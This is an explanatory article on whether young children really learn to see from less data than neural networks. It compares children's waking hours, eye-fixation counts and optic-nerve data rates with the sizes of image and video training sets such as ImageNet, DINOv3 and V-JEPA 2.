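# How much sensory data young children receive, and how it compares with deep-learning training sets

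## The claim that children learn from little data

Sighted children learn to recognise objects in their first few years, mostly without lessons. Computer programs can learn to do the same by training on collections of pictures, the largest of which grew from about a million photographs in 2012 to a hundred billion in 2025. By comparison, children seem to learn from far less data. Psychologists cite this comparison in the old dispute over how much of the mind is inborn. AI researchers take it as a hint that better ways of learning have yet to be found.

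Children recognise examples of roughly 300 kinds of object by the age of two, according to earlier research cited in *Toddler-Inspired Visual Object Learning* (Bambach, Crandall and colleagues, 2018). Toddlers can also extend a newly learned name to things they have never seen. By 2018, image-recognition programs had matched and sometimes beaten adults on some tests, but they used much larger amounts of carefully labelled training data. Bambach and colleagues concluded that toddlers "are still more efficient learners". *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) argued more broadly that human learning stands out from machine learning for "its richness and its efficiency", and that children go far beyond the sparse events they observe.

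Efficiency here means data efficiency (or sample efficiency), which is how much ability a learner gains from a given amount of input. Orhan (2021), in *How much human-like visual experience do current self-supervised learning algorithms need*, pointed out that the only reliable way to settle the matter would be to reproduce everything a growing child senses, as faithfully as possible, and train a machine on it. Nobody can do this yet, so the evidence has to come in pieces, and writing the claim out helps show which part of it each piece bears on.

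### The argument in premises

1. A child's input is much smaller than a network's.
2. The child's ability is as good as the network's, or better.
3. Nothing else, such as evolution, makes up the difference.

Therefore children learn more from each sample.

Researchers can test each premise separately. They can measure the size of the input once they have chosen a unit. The natural way to compare ability is to give children and machines the same pictures and score both. *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases* (Orhan and Lake, 2023) cites two such comparisons, from 2020 and 2022, in which children aged four or five could outperform highly capable image-recognition models.

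The comparison depends heavily, however, on which ability is tested. A toddler recognizes fewer categories than a program trained on the standard benchmark, which involves sorting photographs into 1,000 categories, more than a hundred of them dog breeds. Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2022), in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, made the comparison fairer by using 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair. They tested robustness, or how well recognition holds up on pictures distorted in ways the learner has not trained on.

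The premise about evolution is harder to assess, because evolution could make up the difference in two ways, and only one of them undermines the conclusion. If part of the ability is already there at birth, the child did not gain it from input, and it shouldn't count towards data efficiency. If evolution instead supplied a good way of learning, the child does get more out of each sample. Huber and colleagues argue for something like the latter. An animal has to spot food and predators in snow, fog and darkness, and by their estimate a childhood is too short to collect as many images as the most robust machines train on, so natural selection should favour animals that learn from little data.

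Lake and colleagues describe "start-up software" that children have early in life, including a basic grasp of how objects move and what other people want. They think it speeds up all later learning, but their account does not require it to be innate. Infants might learn some of it in their first months, in which case a count of the data children learn from should include those months.

Huber and colleagues list several possible explanations besides evolution. A child's visual input is continuous, it comes with touch and hearing, and the brain may recombine old memories into new training data during dreams and imagination. If the brain does this, counting only what reaches the eyes will understate how much data the child learns from.

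### How a network learns from pictures

A computer represents a photograph as a grid of numbers. A common format has 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers in total. A neural network passes these numbers through layers of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight, which multiplies the number passing along it. A network is called "deep" if it has at least one layer between input and output, and many have dozens. In a network that sorts photographs, the last layer produces one score for each category. Before training, the weights are usually random, so the scores don't indicate what a photograph shows.

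In supervised learning, or training with labels, the computer scores a small batch of pictures and compares the scores with the correct labels. A procedure called backpropagation then works out which small change to each weight would reduce the error. The computer makes these changes and repeats the process with the next batch.

People have to write the labels, which is slow, so developers looked for substitutes. One is text that already accompanies a picture online, such as a caption or hashtag. Training on such text is called weakly supervised learning. Self-supervised learning uses no labels and trains the network on a task built from the pictures themselves. In a widely used method called DINO, two copies of a network receive differently altered versions of the same picture, and training pulls one copy's output towards the other's. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes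 a video model from Meta that learns by predicting hidden parts of a clip. The model predicts its own internal representation of those parts, so it can ignore details nobody could predict, such as the exact position of each blade of grass.

After self-supervised training, a network still can't name anything. One remedy is fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller, usually labelled, set of examples. Orhan fine-tuned networks on 13 labelled photographs from each of 1,000 categories, about the number two people had received in the test he was copying. Bambach and colleagues took networks already trained on a standard photograph collection and trained them further on what toddlers saw while playing with 24 toys. Their results can show that one set of views trains a network better than another, but not how little data a network needs when it starts untrained.

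Any learner also starts with some inductive bias, which is anything built in before training that favours some conclusions over others. A convolutional network applies the same filters at every position in an image, so what it learns about an edge in one corner applies across the whole image. Orhan and Lake call biases like this generic, and contrast them with the domain-specific biases about objects, agents and space that some psychologists attribute to infants. The argument over evolution is largely about how strong the child's biases are and where they come from.

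### Dataset size, sample size and the learning curve

"Amount of data" can mean either dataset size or sample size, and the two can differ a hundredfold. Dataset size is the number of different images, or hours of video, in a training set. Sample size is the number of times the network receives an image, which is the number of images multiplied by the number of epochs (full passes through the training set). One network in Huber and colleagues' comparison trained for 90 epochs on 1.28 million photographs, so its sample size was about 115 million.

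Huber and colleagues' results bear on whether dataset size or sample size matters more for learning. They found similar robustness in a network trained on 14 million images and one trained on 940 million, a 67-fold difference in dataset size. The sample sizes differed only about 2.3-fold, at 420 million and 978 million, because the first network went through its images 30 times. Huber and colleagues suspect that repetition works partly because developers crop, flip and recolour the images at random, which makes each pass slightly different.

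There is a further trap in the phrase "more from each sample". Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, note that error often follows a power law in the amount of data x:

error = α·x^(−c) + ε

Here ε is a floor that more data cannot lower, α sets the scale of the rest, and c determines how fast the rest shrinks as data grows. Halving the part above the floor takes 2^(1/c) times as much data, which is four times as much when c is 0.5 and sixteen times as much when c is 0.25. Wang and colleagues fitted values of c in this range to common tests.

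Any learner on such a curve therefore gains less from each extra sample than from the one before. Dividing ability by the number of images seen will make a child look more efficient than a network trained on billions of images, even if both learn in exactly the same way. A fair comparison measures their ability after the same amount of input, or how much input each needs to reach the same ability.

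### How large the machine training sets are

The usual starting point is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose standard training set has about 1.28 million images in 1,000 categories. A larger version has about 14 million. Later collections came from the web and social media. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes a self-supervised image model from Meta, for which the team selected 1,689 million images from roughly 17 billion public Instagram pictures. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025) also used no labels, with 2 billion web images and up to 8 billion presentations. The largest image set, built by Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind, has 100 billion pictures with their accompanying web text, ten times the previous record.

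Video sets have grown as well. V-JEPA 2 trained on about 22 million samples, comprising over a million hours of internet video and a million still images. *Learning from Next-Frame Prediction* (2026) used about 145 million images and 24 million videos, matching the overall count for V-JEPA 2's successor, *V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026). *Xray-Visual Models* (Mishra, Lin and colleagues, 2026), also from Meta, reports a much larger set, with over 15 billion image-text pairs (about 10 billion after filtering, according to its description of the data) and 10 billion pairs of a video with a hashtag. It puts the video at close to 10 million hours, which is under four seconds per pair. The paper calls this the largest curated set for training a vision model, though Wang and colleagues' nearly unfiltered collection has more pictures.

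| Training set | Different images or videos | Labels | Sample size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, standard | 1.28 million images | People | 95 to 115 million | Huber and colleagues |
| ImageNet, larger version | 14 million images | People | 420 million | Huber and colleagues |
| SWSL | 940 million images | Mostly another network's guesses | 978 million | Huber and colleagues |
| SWAG | 3.6 billion images | Hashtags | 7.2 billion | Huber and colleagues |
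| DINOv3 | About 1.7 billion images | None | 4.1 billion in the first million steps | Siméoni and colleagues |
| WebLI-100B | 100 billion images | Web text | Up to 100 billion | Wang and colleagues |
| V-JEPA 2 | Over 1 million hours of video, 1 million images | None | 405 million clips (one network) | Assran and colleagues; *Probing Where Surprise Happens* |
| Xray-Visual | 10 to 15 billion images, close to 10 million hours of video | Captions and hashtags | — | Mishra and colleagues |

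The DINOv3 sample size is 4,096 images per batch multiplied by a million batches. The number of times each image was used varied widely around the average. Siméoni and colleagues used only standard ImageNet for a tenth of the batches, so each of its photographs was used about 320 times, compared with roughly twice for the other images.

The V-JEPA 2 training collection contains a million hours of video, but a network need not see all of it during training. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) reports 405 million clip presentations for one of the V-JEPA 2 networks. If each clip lasted two seconds, the length the paper assumes for a model of its own, the total would be about 225,000 hours. At four seconds, it would be about 450,000. These totals include still images, which made up a quarter of the samples. Comparing "a million hours" with a childhood therefore probably overstates what this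 network received by a factor of two or more.

The table also lists how much data developers used, which may be far more than a given ability requires. Orhan reports that an ordinary network trained only on the 1.28 million labelled ImageNet photographs names the right category 79.3% of the time. Mishra and colleagues reach 89.3% with billions of images and a network more than twenty times larger. The error rate is roughly halved with something like ten thousand times as many images, and part of that improvement comes from the larger network.

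Other results also show that "networks need billions of images" is too strong as a general statement. When Assran and colleagues increased their training set from 2 million to 22 million videos, average accuracy over six tests rose by one percentage point. Wang and colleagues trained every network on 100 billion image presentations, drawn from 1, 10 or 100 billion different images, and their largest network's error on ImageNet was 29.6%, 25.6% and 24.9% respectively. The increase from 10 to 100 billion made no significant difference on standard tests, but it did help with rarer material. A mid-sized network's accuracy at identifying where in the world household photographs were taken rose from 35.9% to 41.7%. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026) used 161 million images, a tenth of DINOv3's set, and attributes its gains to the training method. The claim has more support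 for robustness, where Huber and colleagues found that networks trained only on standard ImageNet performed far below human level.

Networks also benefit from earlier work that a count of their training images leaves out. Siméoni and colleagues sorted their 17 billion images with the help of an earlier network, DINOv2, which had been trained on 142 million images. Assran and colleagues filtered their YouTube footage to resemble the training sets of several standard tests. A comparison that has to include evolution on the child's side should arguably include this help on the network's side.

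### What to count for a child

There is no agreed unit for measuring the data a child receives. It can be counted in hours, images, bytes, different objects, named objects or actions, and the choice of unit can change whether the child or the model is counted as having received more.

Which of two training sets is larger can depend on how the data is counted. V-JEPA 2's training set has less than a seventieth as many samples as DINOv3's. But its million hours of video, split into five frames per second, would yield 18 billion images, more than ten times DINOv3's total.

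Measuring sensory data in hours requires the fewest assumptions and works well for comparisons with video. Photographs have no duration, so comparing with them requires choosing a number of images per second. Orhan sampled 1,301 hours of video at five frames a second and got about 23 million images. At 30 frames a second, the rate of Bambach and colleagues' head cameras, the same footage would have given 140 million. Huber and colleagues based their rate on fixations, the brief pauses of the eye between jumps, which ties it to how people look. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has used bytes to argue that a young child takes in a great deal of data, but a count in bytes depends on where along the path from eye to brain one measures and on whether near-identical moments count in full.

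Counting different objects rather than images corrects for that repetition. ImageNet's photographs come from many people in many places, whereas a toddler looks at the same few cups and shoes again and again, so a child may receive a huge number of images but see few different objects. Named objects are the closest match to labelled training pictures, and they are scarcer still. In *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences*, Frank, Tan and colleagues (2026) paired frames from children's head cameras with the words spoken at that moment. By an automatic rating, the words referred to something visible in only about a tenth of the pairs, though a check against human judges suggests nearer 16%. Their best network learned words better from that tenth alone than from the full set.

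Actions may affect the comparison most, because a child can turn a toy over and see its other side, while a collection of photographs contains no such events. Assran and colleagues did train V-JEPA 2 further on how a robot arm's movements change the camera's view, but they used less than 62 hours of robot video, which is less experience of acting than an active toddler gets within weeks.

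## Counting waking hours, eye fixations and images

A child sees a continuous scene rather than separate photographs like those in a training set, so counting the child's images requires deciding how long the child has been looking and where one image ends and the next begins. Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2023) stated both choices explicitly in what they call a back-of-the-envelope calculation, which they made to compare the children in their recognition experiment with the networks.

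### The published estimate

The youngest children in the experiment were 4 to 6 years old, with a mean age of 5.13. Using a ten-year study of sleep habits, Huber and colleagues estimated that a child of that age has been awake for 99.41 million seconds in total. They took the fixation as their stand-in for a still image, because that is when the eye takes in most of its information. When children of this age looked over pictures, their fixations lasted 390 milliseconds on average, which makes 2.56 a second. Hence:

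99.41 million seconds × 2.56 fixations a second ≈ 254 million fixations

This is the maximum, which counts every fixation as a new image. Dividing it by 3 gives 84.8 million images, or roughly one a second. Dividing it by 24 gives 10.6 million, or roughly one every eight seconds. Huber and colleagues think the true number for a five-year-old is most likely between those two.

They also give a minimum of 4.24 million images, which they describe as one new image a minute. That description is wrong, because the figure is the number of fixations divided by 60, and 60 fixations of 390 milliseconds take only 23 seconds. One image a minute would give 1.66 million. The 2022 preprint has the same figures throughout, including this error. The error doesn't affect the preferred range, but it matters for some comparisons with networks, because the true minimum is only slightly larger than ImageNet.

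### How long a child has been awake

The waking time of 99.41 million seconds also looks too high. It equals about 27,600 hours, or 14.7 hours a day from birth to age 5.13. Huber and colleagues themselves report that babies in their first year are awake for 11.5 hours a day and adults for 16.5. To average 14.7 hours, a child would have to be awake for about 15.5 hours a day from the first birthday onwards, nearly as long as an adult.

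The figures for older children also suggest that the total for the first five years is too high. Between the 4-to-6 group and the 7-to-9 group, the waking total grows by about 14.0 hours a day, so the calculation has children awake for longer each day before the age of five than after it. The sum may include one year too many, since the five-year total spread over six years comes to a believable 12.6 hours a day, but nothing in the paper confirms this.

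Better data on small children's sleep come from *Normal sleep patterns in infants and children* (Galland, Taylor and colleagues, 2012), which pooled 34 studies from 18 countries in which parents filled in diaries or questionnaires. Children slept an average of 12.8 hours a day under the age of two and 11.9 hours from two to five. Subtracting these averages from 24 hours and adding up the days gives about 8,200 waking hours by the second birthday and 22,000 by age 5.13. *Sleep‐related disorders in children*, a medical review, gives a similar figure of 8,000 waking hours by age two.

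Galland and colleagues also fitted an equation to sleep between birth and age twelve:

hours of sleep a day = 10.49 − 5.56 × (√(age/10) − 0.71)

The pooled sleep data imply an average of 12.2 waking hours a day from birth to age 5.13, or about 22,900 hours in total. Frank and colleagues assumed 4,000 waking hours a year when they converted their networks' training data into years of childhood. That is 11 hours a day, or 20,500 hours by the same age. Their figure fits the first two years well but is a little low for the next three, when the sleep data imply about 4,400 hours a year.

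Even a child who slept only the minimum in Galland and colleagues' normal range at every age would be awake for about 26,600 hours, fewer than Huber and colleagues' average. The diaries in the pooled data probably miss some waking time, because parents don't notice every time a baby wakes at night, though a baby lying quietly in the dark isn't seeing much. Children in predominantly Asian countries slept about an hour less a day than children elsewhere, which would add about 1,900 waking hours by age 5.13. About 20,000 to 23,000 waking hours seems a reasonable estimate for a typical child of that age.

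### How often the eyes stop

The fixation rate is less certain than the waking time. Fixations last from a tenth of a second to two seconds, depending on age and activity, and people spend only part of the day inspecting pictures. The figure of 2.56 fixations a second also comes from dividing one second by the length of a fixation, which leaves no time for blinks or for the eye movements between fixations.

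A much larger study, *Protracted development of gaze behaviour* (Linka, Karimpur and de Haas, 2025), found a lower rate. It tracked the eye movements of 6,720 people aged 5 to 72 as they looked freely at 40 everyday scenes in a booth at a science museum. Five- and six-year-olds made 2.01 fixations a second, and the rate rose to 2.39 at ages 15 and 16. Linka and colleagues call these rates conservative because their software could merge two fixations separated by a very small eye movement. The true rate for a five-year-old looking at pictures may therefore be between 2.0 and 2.6 fixations a second.

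Babies move their eyes less often than older children. In *Dissociable genetic influences on eye movements during abstract versus naturalistic social scene*, Portugal, Taylor and colleagues (2025) showed videos of people to 536 five-month-old twins. Their fixations averaged 553 milliseconds, which means at most 1.8 a second, and 603 milliseconds on scrambled versions of the same videos. Fixations are longer still in the first weeks. *Parsing eye-tracking data of variable quality to provide accurate fixation duration estimates* describes earlier work in which babies of one to two months looked at still pictures with series of long fixations close together. By three to four months, more of the fixations lasted under half a second. Huber and colleagues applied a five-year-old's rate from birth, so they counted too many fixations in infancy.

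An older estimate overcounts by much more. In the TED talk *How we're teaching computers to understand pictures* (transcript on Digitalcast), Li (2015) treated the eyes as cameras that take a picture about every 200 milliseconds, and estimated that a child has seen hundreds of millions of pictures by age three. That rate does give 216 million pictures over 12,000 waking hours, but Huber and colleagues' rate would give 111 million.

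Here is the sum again with different inputs, always for a child aged 5.13:

| Source of waking hours | Hours awake | Fixations a second | Total fixations | Images (fixations divided by 24 and by 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huber and colleagues | 27,600 | 2.56 | 254 million | 10.6 to 84.8 million |
| Galland and colleagues, equation | 22,900 | 2.56 | 211 million | 8.8 to 70 million |
| Galland and colleagues, averages by age | 22,000 | 2.56 | 203 million | 8.5 to 68 million |
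| Frank and colleagues | 20,500 | 2.56 | 189 million | 7.9 to 63 million |
| Galland and colleagues, averages by age | 22,000 | 1.8 before age two, 2.01 after | 153 million | 6.4 to 51 million |

A five-year-old has made somewhere between 150 and 250 million fixations, so the published estimate is probably too high but has the right order of magnitude. The choice of what to divide by matters far more, since the top of the preferred range is eight times the bottom.

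### When a fixation counts as a new image

A child eating breakfast may look at the cup, the spoon, the cup again, a parent's face and then the cup once more. These are five fixations in about two seconds, but they are hardly five separate images like the 1.28 million in ImageNet. What a person sees often changes little for long stretches, and head-camera recordings show toddlers looking at a small number of objects over and over. Huber and colleagues therefore divide the fixation count to estimate the number of images.

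The museum data suggest that this matters more for young children. Linka and colleagues reported that, across the 40 scenes, five- and six-year-olds looked at 107 objects on average and 15- and 16-year-olds at 142. The older group looked at a third more objects with only a fifth more fixations per second, so the younger children's fixations were less spread out across objects.

None of this justifies dividing by 3, or by 24. Huber and colleagues say that only their maximum estimate reflects a natural limit, and they call the other three "reasonable guesses". They also leave open whether the repetition in a child's surroundings is a drawback or a help. Many similar views of one cup might be what a child needs to recognise it from any angle, or to learn its name. People also tend to look where they will learn most, whereas a network receives whatever photograph comes next, so a fixation could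 be worth more than a random web image.

The divisor is less arbitrary if it is read as a number of epochs. Dividing by 24 then assumes that the child has seen 10.6 million different images and looked at each of them 24 times. The 254 million fixations are still the child's sample size, while the 10.6 million is an estimate of dataset size. Huber and colleagues similarly recommend comparing their two higher estimates (84.8 and 254 million) with the number of presentations a network receives, and their two lower ones (4.24 and 10.6 million) with the number of different images in its training set.

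A child's repeated looks at the same thing are only loosely comparable to training epochs. A network usually processes the rest of the collection before repeating a photograph, whereas many of a child's repeated looks come seconds apart. The child's looks do differ slightly in angle and light, much as photographs differ between passes when developers crop and recolour them.

### The child's images and the networks' images

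The preferred range for a five-year-old, 10.6 to 84.8 million images, is 8 to 66 times the size of ImageNet, which has 1.28 million photographs. But one of the ImageNet networks in the study received 115 million image presentations, more than the top of the child's range. SWAG, the network trained on the most data, received 7.2 billion presentations, which is 85 to 680 times the child's range.

With the lowest inputs in the table, the child receives 5 to 40 times as many images as ImageNet contains, but 140 to 1,100 times fewer than the number of image presentations in SWAG's training. The corrections therefore make the child look somewhat more efficient, but they don't change which side has more images in any of these comparisons.

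It is fairer to compare total presentations and different images separately. If every fixation counts as a presentation, the five-year-old has had 254 million, about twice as many as the ImageNet network and 1/28 as many as SWAG. The gap with SWAG is much wider for different images, since its 3.6 billion photographs are 340 times the child's 10.6 million. A low estimate of one new image per waking minute, over 22,000 hours, gives the child 1.32 million, close to the size of the standard ImageNet training set.

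The case that should worry anyone who thinks the result is settled is BiT-M, the network trained on the larger, 14-million-image version of ImageNet. Huber and colleagues found it about as robust as a child of six or seven. By their lower estimate, a child also reaches 14 million images at around six and three quarters. Counted by dataset size, then, this network needs no more data than the child does. (They attribute the match to counting one image for every waking second, but that would give the child over 100 million. The figures fit one image every eight seconds.)

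Counted by presentations, the child received fewer images than BiT-M, but how many fewer depends again on the time allotted to each image. BiT-M received 420 million presentations. Interpolating between Huber and colleagues' age groups gives a child of that age about 112 million images at roughly one a second, or 336 million if every fixation counts. The network therefore used nearly four times as many images as the child by the first count, and a quarter more by the second. Huber and colleagues acknowledge BiT-M as an exception on dataset size, but they conclude that children are more data-efficient "irrespective of the choice of metric", which is a bit strong.

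The comparison with SWAG is stronger evidence that children need less data. SWAG was about as robust as 13- to 15-year-olds, who have made 779 million fixations by the published calculation. Even if each fixation counts as an image, the network needed about nine times as much input.

Huber and colleagues argue that evolution should favour efficient learners because people can't collect as many images as robust networks train on. That is true of a five-year-old, whose 254 million fixations fall short of BiT-M's 420 million image presentations. But people pass BiT-M's total by their early teens, and Huber and colleagues estimate that they reach two billion fixations by age 28, about twice the 940 million images used to train another network, SWSL. The argument works best for small children, who already show most of the robustness that adults do.

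### Frames and hours

A child's visual data no longer looks small if it is counted in video frames. At 4,000 waking hours a year, a child has been awake for 16,000 hours by the fourth birthday. A camera running at 30 frames a second would record about 1.7 billion frames in that time, roughly the number of images in DINOv3's training set.

However, 30 frames a second is a camera's rate, with no particular connection to how the eye works. It turns each fixation of 390 milliseconds into about 12 nearly identical pictures. Frank and colleagues sampled the BabyView recordings at one frame a second, which gave them 9.7 million frames from 2,701 hours. At that rate, the four-year-old's 16,000 hours would yield 58 million frames. Sampling once every eight seconds would yield 7.2 million, 240 times fewer than the 1.7 billion at 30 frames a second. A network can learn from how things move between the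 extra frames, but they are clearly less useful than an equal number of photographs of different places.

Counting video frames for the child but photographs for the model makes their totals look similar. Comparing video with video avoids this problem, because any frame rate applies equally to both. The video model V-JEPA 2 has a training collection of over a million hours, at least 62 times the child's 16,000 hours. Meta's Xray-Visual models use close to 10 million hours, about 600 times the child's total. At 30 frames a second, V-JEPA 2's million hours would amount to 108 billion frames.

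The gap is somewhat smaller if only the hours a network received are counted. One V-JEPA 2 network received an estimated 225,000 to 450,000 hours, or 14 to 28 times the child's total.

Photographs can also be converted into hours by assuming that someone looks at each for one fixation of 390 milliseconds. Viewing standard ImageNet once would then take 139 hours, less than two weeks of a small child's waking life. Its 115 million presentations would take 12,500 hours, or about three years. DINOv3's photographs, seen once each, would take 183,000 hours, and SWAG's 7.2 billion presentations would take 780,000 hours, or 195 years at 4,000 waking hours a year. This conversion treats a glance at a photograph as equal to a glance at the living room. That favors the child in one respect, because the next photograph nearly always shows something new.

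### Replay in sleep and imagination

All these counts cover only waking hours, but the brain may also learn during sleep. Huber and colleagues liken the recombining of memories in dreams and imagination to experience replay, a technique in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in which a program stores its past experiences and trains on them repeatedly. If the comparison holds, children and networks might both rely on very large datasets, though children would generate most of their own data.

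Whether replay should count depends on the unit. If the brain replays the day's events at night, that is most like training for extra epochs, which increases sample size but not dataset size. A dream that combines two memories into a scene the child has never seen is closer to the altered copies that developers make of their photographs, which don't count as new images in the training set either. So replay wouldn't change how much data the child has received from the world, or the child's data efficiency measured against that input. But it would change the explanation for that efficiency, because the child might learn no more from each presentation than a network does and have had many more presentations than anyone counted.

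Huber and colleagues draw most of their evidence from machine learning. They describe a 2022 model by Deperrois and colleagues that alternates between processing outside images and two kinds of offline training. In one, loosely modelled on non-REM sleep, the network reconstructs disturbed versions of images from its stored representations. In the other, modelled on REM sleep, it blends several stored representations and generates a new image from the mixture. Adding these phases made the network more robust and made its internal representations of different categories easier to separate. Other researchers have used reinforcement learning to train programs inside a learned simulation of the programs' surroundings, and the programs could then solve various tasks.

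These results support the idea that offline learning can help, but they don't show how much of it children do. Huber and colleagues measured only external input, and they say their experiment can't answer that question.

The amount of replay needed can still be calculated. By Galland and colleagues' averages, a child aged 5.13 years has been awake for 22,000 hours, made about 203 million fixations, and slept for roughly 23,000 hours. To bring the child's total up to BiT-M's 420 million presentations, the brain would have to replay 2.6 images in every second of sleep since birth, which doesn't sound absurd, as a waking child fixates at about the same rate. Reaching SWSL's 978 million would take 9 images a second, and SWAG's 7.2 billion would take 85. If replay occupied only a fifth of sleep, each rate would be five times higher. Imagination during the day would lower the rates somewhat, but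 a memory probably preserves less of a scene than a stored photograph does, so one replay may be worth less than one more epoch.

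## Counting bytes through the optic nerve

Counted in images or hours, the largest training sets contain far more than a child has seen. Yann LeCun counts bytes instead, and finds the child slightly ahead of the largest language models. LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025 and now runs AMI Labs, a company that builds models meant to understand the physical world. In slides from April 2026, LeCun (2026) estimated how much data passes through the eyes of a four-year-old:

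16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million nerve fibres × 1 byte a second ≈ 1.15 × 10^14 bytes

A byte is eight bits, roughly the space one letter takes up in a text file. Each eye's optic nerve has about a million fibres, which gives the 2 million for both eyes. The 16,000 hours are again based on an assumed 4,000 waking hours a year.

LeCun compares this with the text used to train a language model, which he puts at 30 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of three bytes each, or 0.9 × 10^14 bytes. Reading it all would take 400,000 years at nine hours a day. He concludes on his slide that the child "has seen more data than an LLM". The child's total is less than 30% larger, and none of the inputs is that precise. At a Paris conference in 2026, he said the two totals were about equal, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*.

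LeCun uses the calculation mainly to argue that text is too poor a source for human-level intelligence. If the calculation is right, it also undercuts the usual claim that a child learns from much less data than a machine, at least for language models.

### Why older versions said "50 times more"

In slides for a March 2024 talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) estimated that each fibre carries 10 bytes a second, which gives 1.15 × 10^15 bytes by age four. He put the training text at 10 trillion tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10^13 bytes, so the child had received 57 times as much data. He has since cut his estimate of the rate per fibre tenfold and multiplied his estimate of the text by 4.5, which together remove almost all of the child's lead.

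The phrase "50 times more data" comes from a post by LeCun, quoted in *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025). The post rounds the training text down to 10^13 bytes, which would mean the child receives about 100 times more data. The ratio is 50 only if the training text is 2 × 10^13 bytes, the figure on the Harvard slides.

Figures quoted from LeCun's talks and interviews need checking. Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from 2024, gives the rate as 20 megabytes a second, in line with the Harvard slides, but gives the total as "about 10 to 15 bytes", where he plainly meant 10^15. Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes him putting the optic nerve at "about one megabyte per second, give or take", which matches the 2026 slides if he meant one nerve. Any transcript that gives the rate in gigabytes a second must be wrong, because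 two gigabytes a second would come to about 10^17 bytes by age four.

### What the retina sends

Physiologists have measured the data rate per fibre, though not in children. In *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain* (2006), Koch, McLean and colleagues recorded from ganglion cells, whose long fibres make up the optic nerve, while projecting short films onto guinea pig retinas. The films imitated what an eye receives when it jumps, when the animal moves or when an object passes.

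The researchers showed each film 60 to 100 times. If a cell fires differently on two showings of the same film, the difference is noise. So they measured how much a cell's firing varied overall, subtracted the variation between repeats, and counted the rest as information about the film. Each cell sent between 6 and 13 bits a second, depending on its type. Summed across all the cell types, the roughly 100,000 fibres in a guinea pig's optic nerve carried 875,000 bits a second, or 1.1 bytes a second per fibre.

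With a million fibres per eye, a human retina would send about 8.75 million bits a second. Both eyes would send 1.26 × 10^14 bytes in 16,000 hours, which is close to LeCun's newer figure.

The older figure of 10 bytes, or 80 bits, a second is much harder to reconcile with these recordings. Koch and colleagues calculated that, at the firing rates they recorded, each cell could have carried only about 20 to 40 bits a second even with no noise and no wasted spikes. A rate near 80 is possible if the cells fire much faster. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that particularly strong stimuli can make the fibres fire 50 spikes a second. At two bits per spike, that gives one optic nerve a capacity of 100 million bits a second "or less". The guinea pig cells averaged only 3 to 10 spikes a second. The older figure is therefore roughly what the nerves could carry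 under strong stimulation all day, whereas the newer one is roughly what they carry when the eye looks at ordinary scenes.

Even 10^14 is probably an overestimate. Koch and colleagues treated every cell as an independent channel, though they noted that neighbouring cells carry some of the same information. LeCun also counts both eyes in full, although they see largely the same scene. *The restless brain*, a paper on the brain's spontaneous activity, gives much lower figures of a million bits a second leaving the retina and only 10,000 reaching the layer of the visual cortex where the signal arrives.

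The table applies each rate to the same 16,000 hours.

| Where the signal is counted | Bits a second | Bytes by age four | Source of the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cone cells, both eyes, at capacity | 3.2 billion | 2.3 × 10^16 | Zheng and Meister |
| Optic nerves, at capacity | 200 million | 1.4 × 10^15 | Zheng and Meister |
| Optic nerves, natural scenes | 17.5 million | 1.3 × 10^14 | Koch and colleagues |
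| Leaving the retina, lower estimate | 1 million | 7 × 10^12 | *The restless brain* |
| Arriving in the visual cortex | 10,000 | 7 × 10^10 | *The restless brain* |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of more than 300,000, for the same child looking at the same things.

Informal estimates often start with the eye's light-sensitive cells. A forum post, *Data and "tokens" a 30 year old human "trains" on*, multiplies 130 million of these cells by ten signals a second and gets 153 petabytes (1.5 × 10^17 bytes) of vision in 30 years, including time asleep. Commenters objected that nearly all of this data never leaves the eye, and one estimated that the optic nerves carry 1 to 10 million bits a second, at least a hundred times less than the post's rate.

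In a 2023 blog post, *On the efficiency of human intelligence*, James Betker asked how much data a three-year-old would have to take in each second to match the training data of Llama 65B, a language model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. At 16 bits per token and 12 waking hours a day, the answer is 474,000 bits. Betker thought the eyes must easily exceed that, because he had put their input at 26 billion bits a second by treating them as a pair of 576-megapixel cameras. That figure is some 1,500 times too high for the optic nerves, but his conclusion still holds, since the rate from Koch and colleagues, 17.5 million bits a second, is 37 times what the child needs. The margin is much smaller for the 30 trillion tokens on LeCun's 2026 slides, which would require 10 million bits a second.

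### Bytes of pictures instead of bytes of text

LeCun compares a child's vision with text, but image training sets are a more natural comparison for learning to see. An uncompressed image of 256 by 256 pixels, with one byte for each of three colours, takes up 196,608 bytes. At that size, DINOv3's 1.7 billion images come to about 3.3 × 10^14 bytes, nearly three times LeCun's figure for the child.

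| Training set | Uncompressed bytes at 256 × 256 pixels | Compared with the child's 1.15 × 10^14 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1.28 million images | 2.5 × 10^11 | 1/460 |
| DINOv3, 1.7 billion images | 3.3 × 10^14 | 3 times |
| SWAG, 3.6 billion images | 7.1 × 10^14 | 6 times |
| V-JEPA 2, 1 million hours at 5 frames a second | 3.5 × 10^15 | 31 times |
| WebLI-100B, 100 billion images | 2.0 × 10^16 | 170 times |

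So the child has received hundreds of times more bytes than ImageNet contains and is within a factor of three of DINOv3's training set, but has received far fewer bytes than the largest image and video datasets contain.

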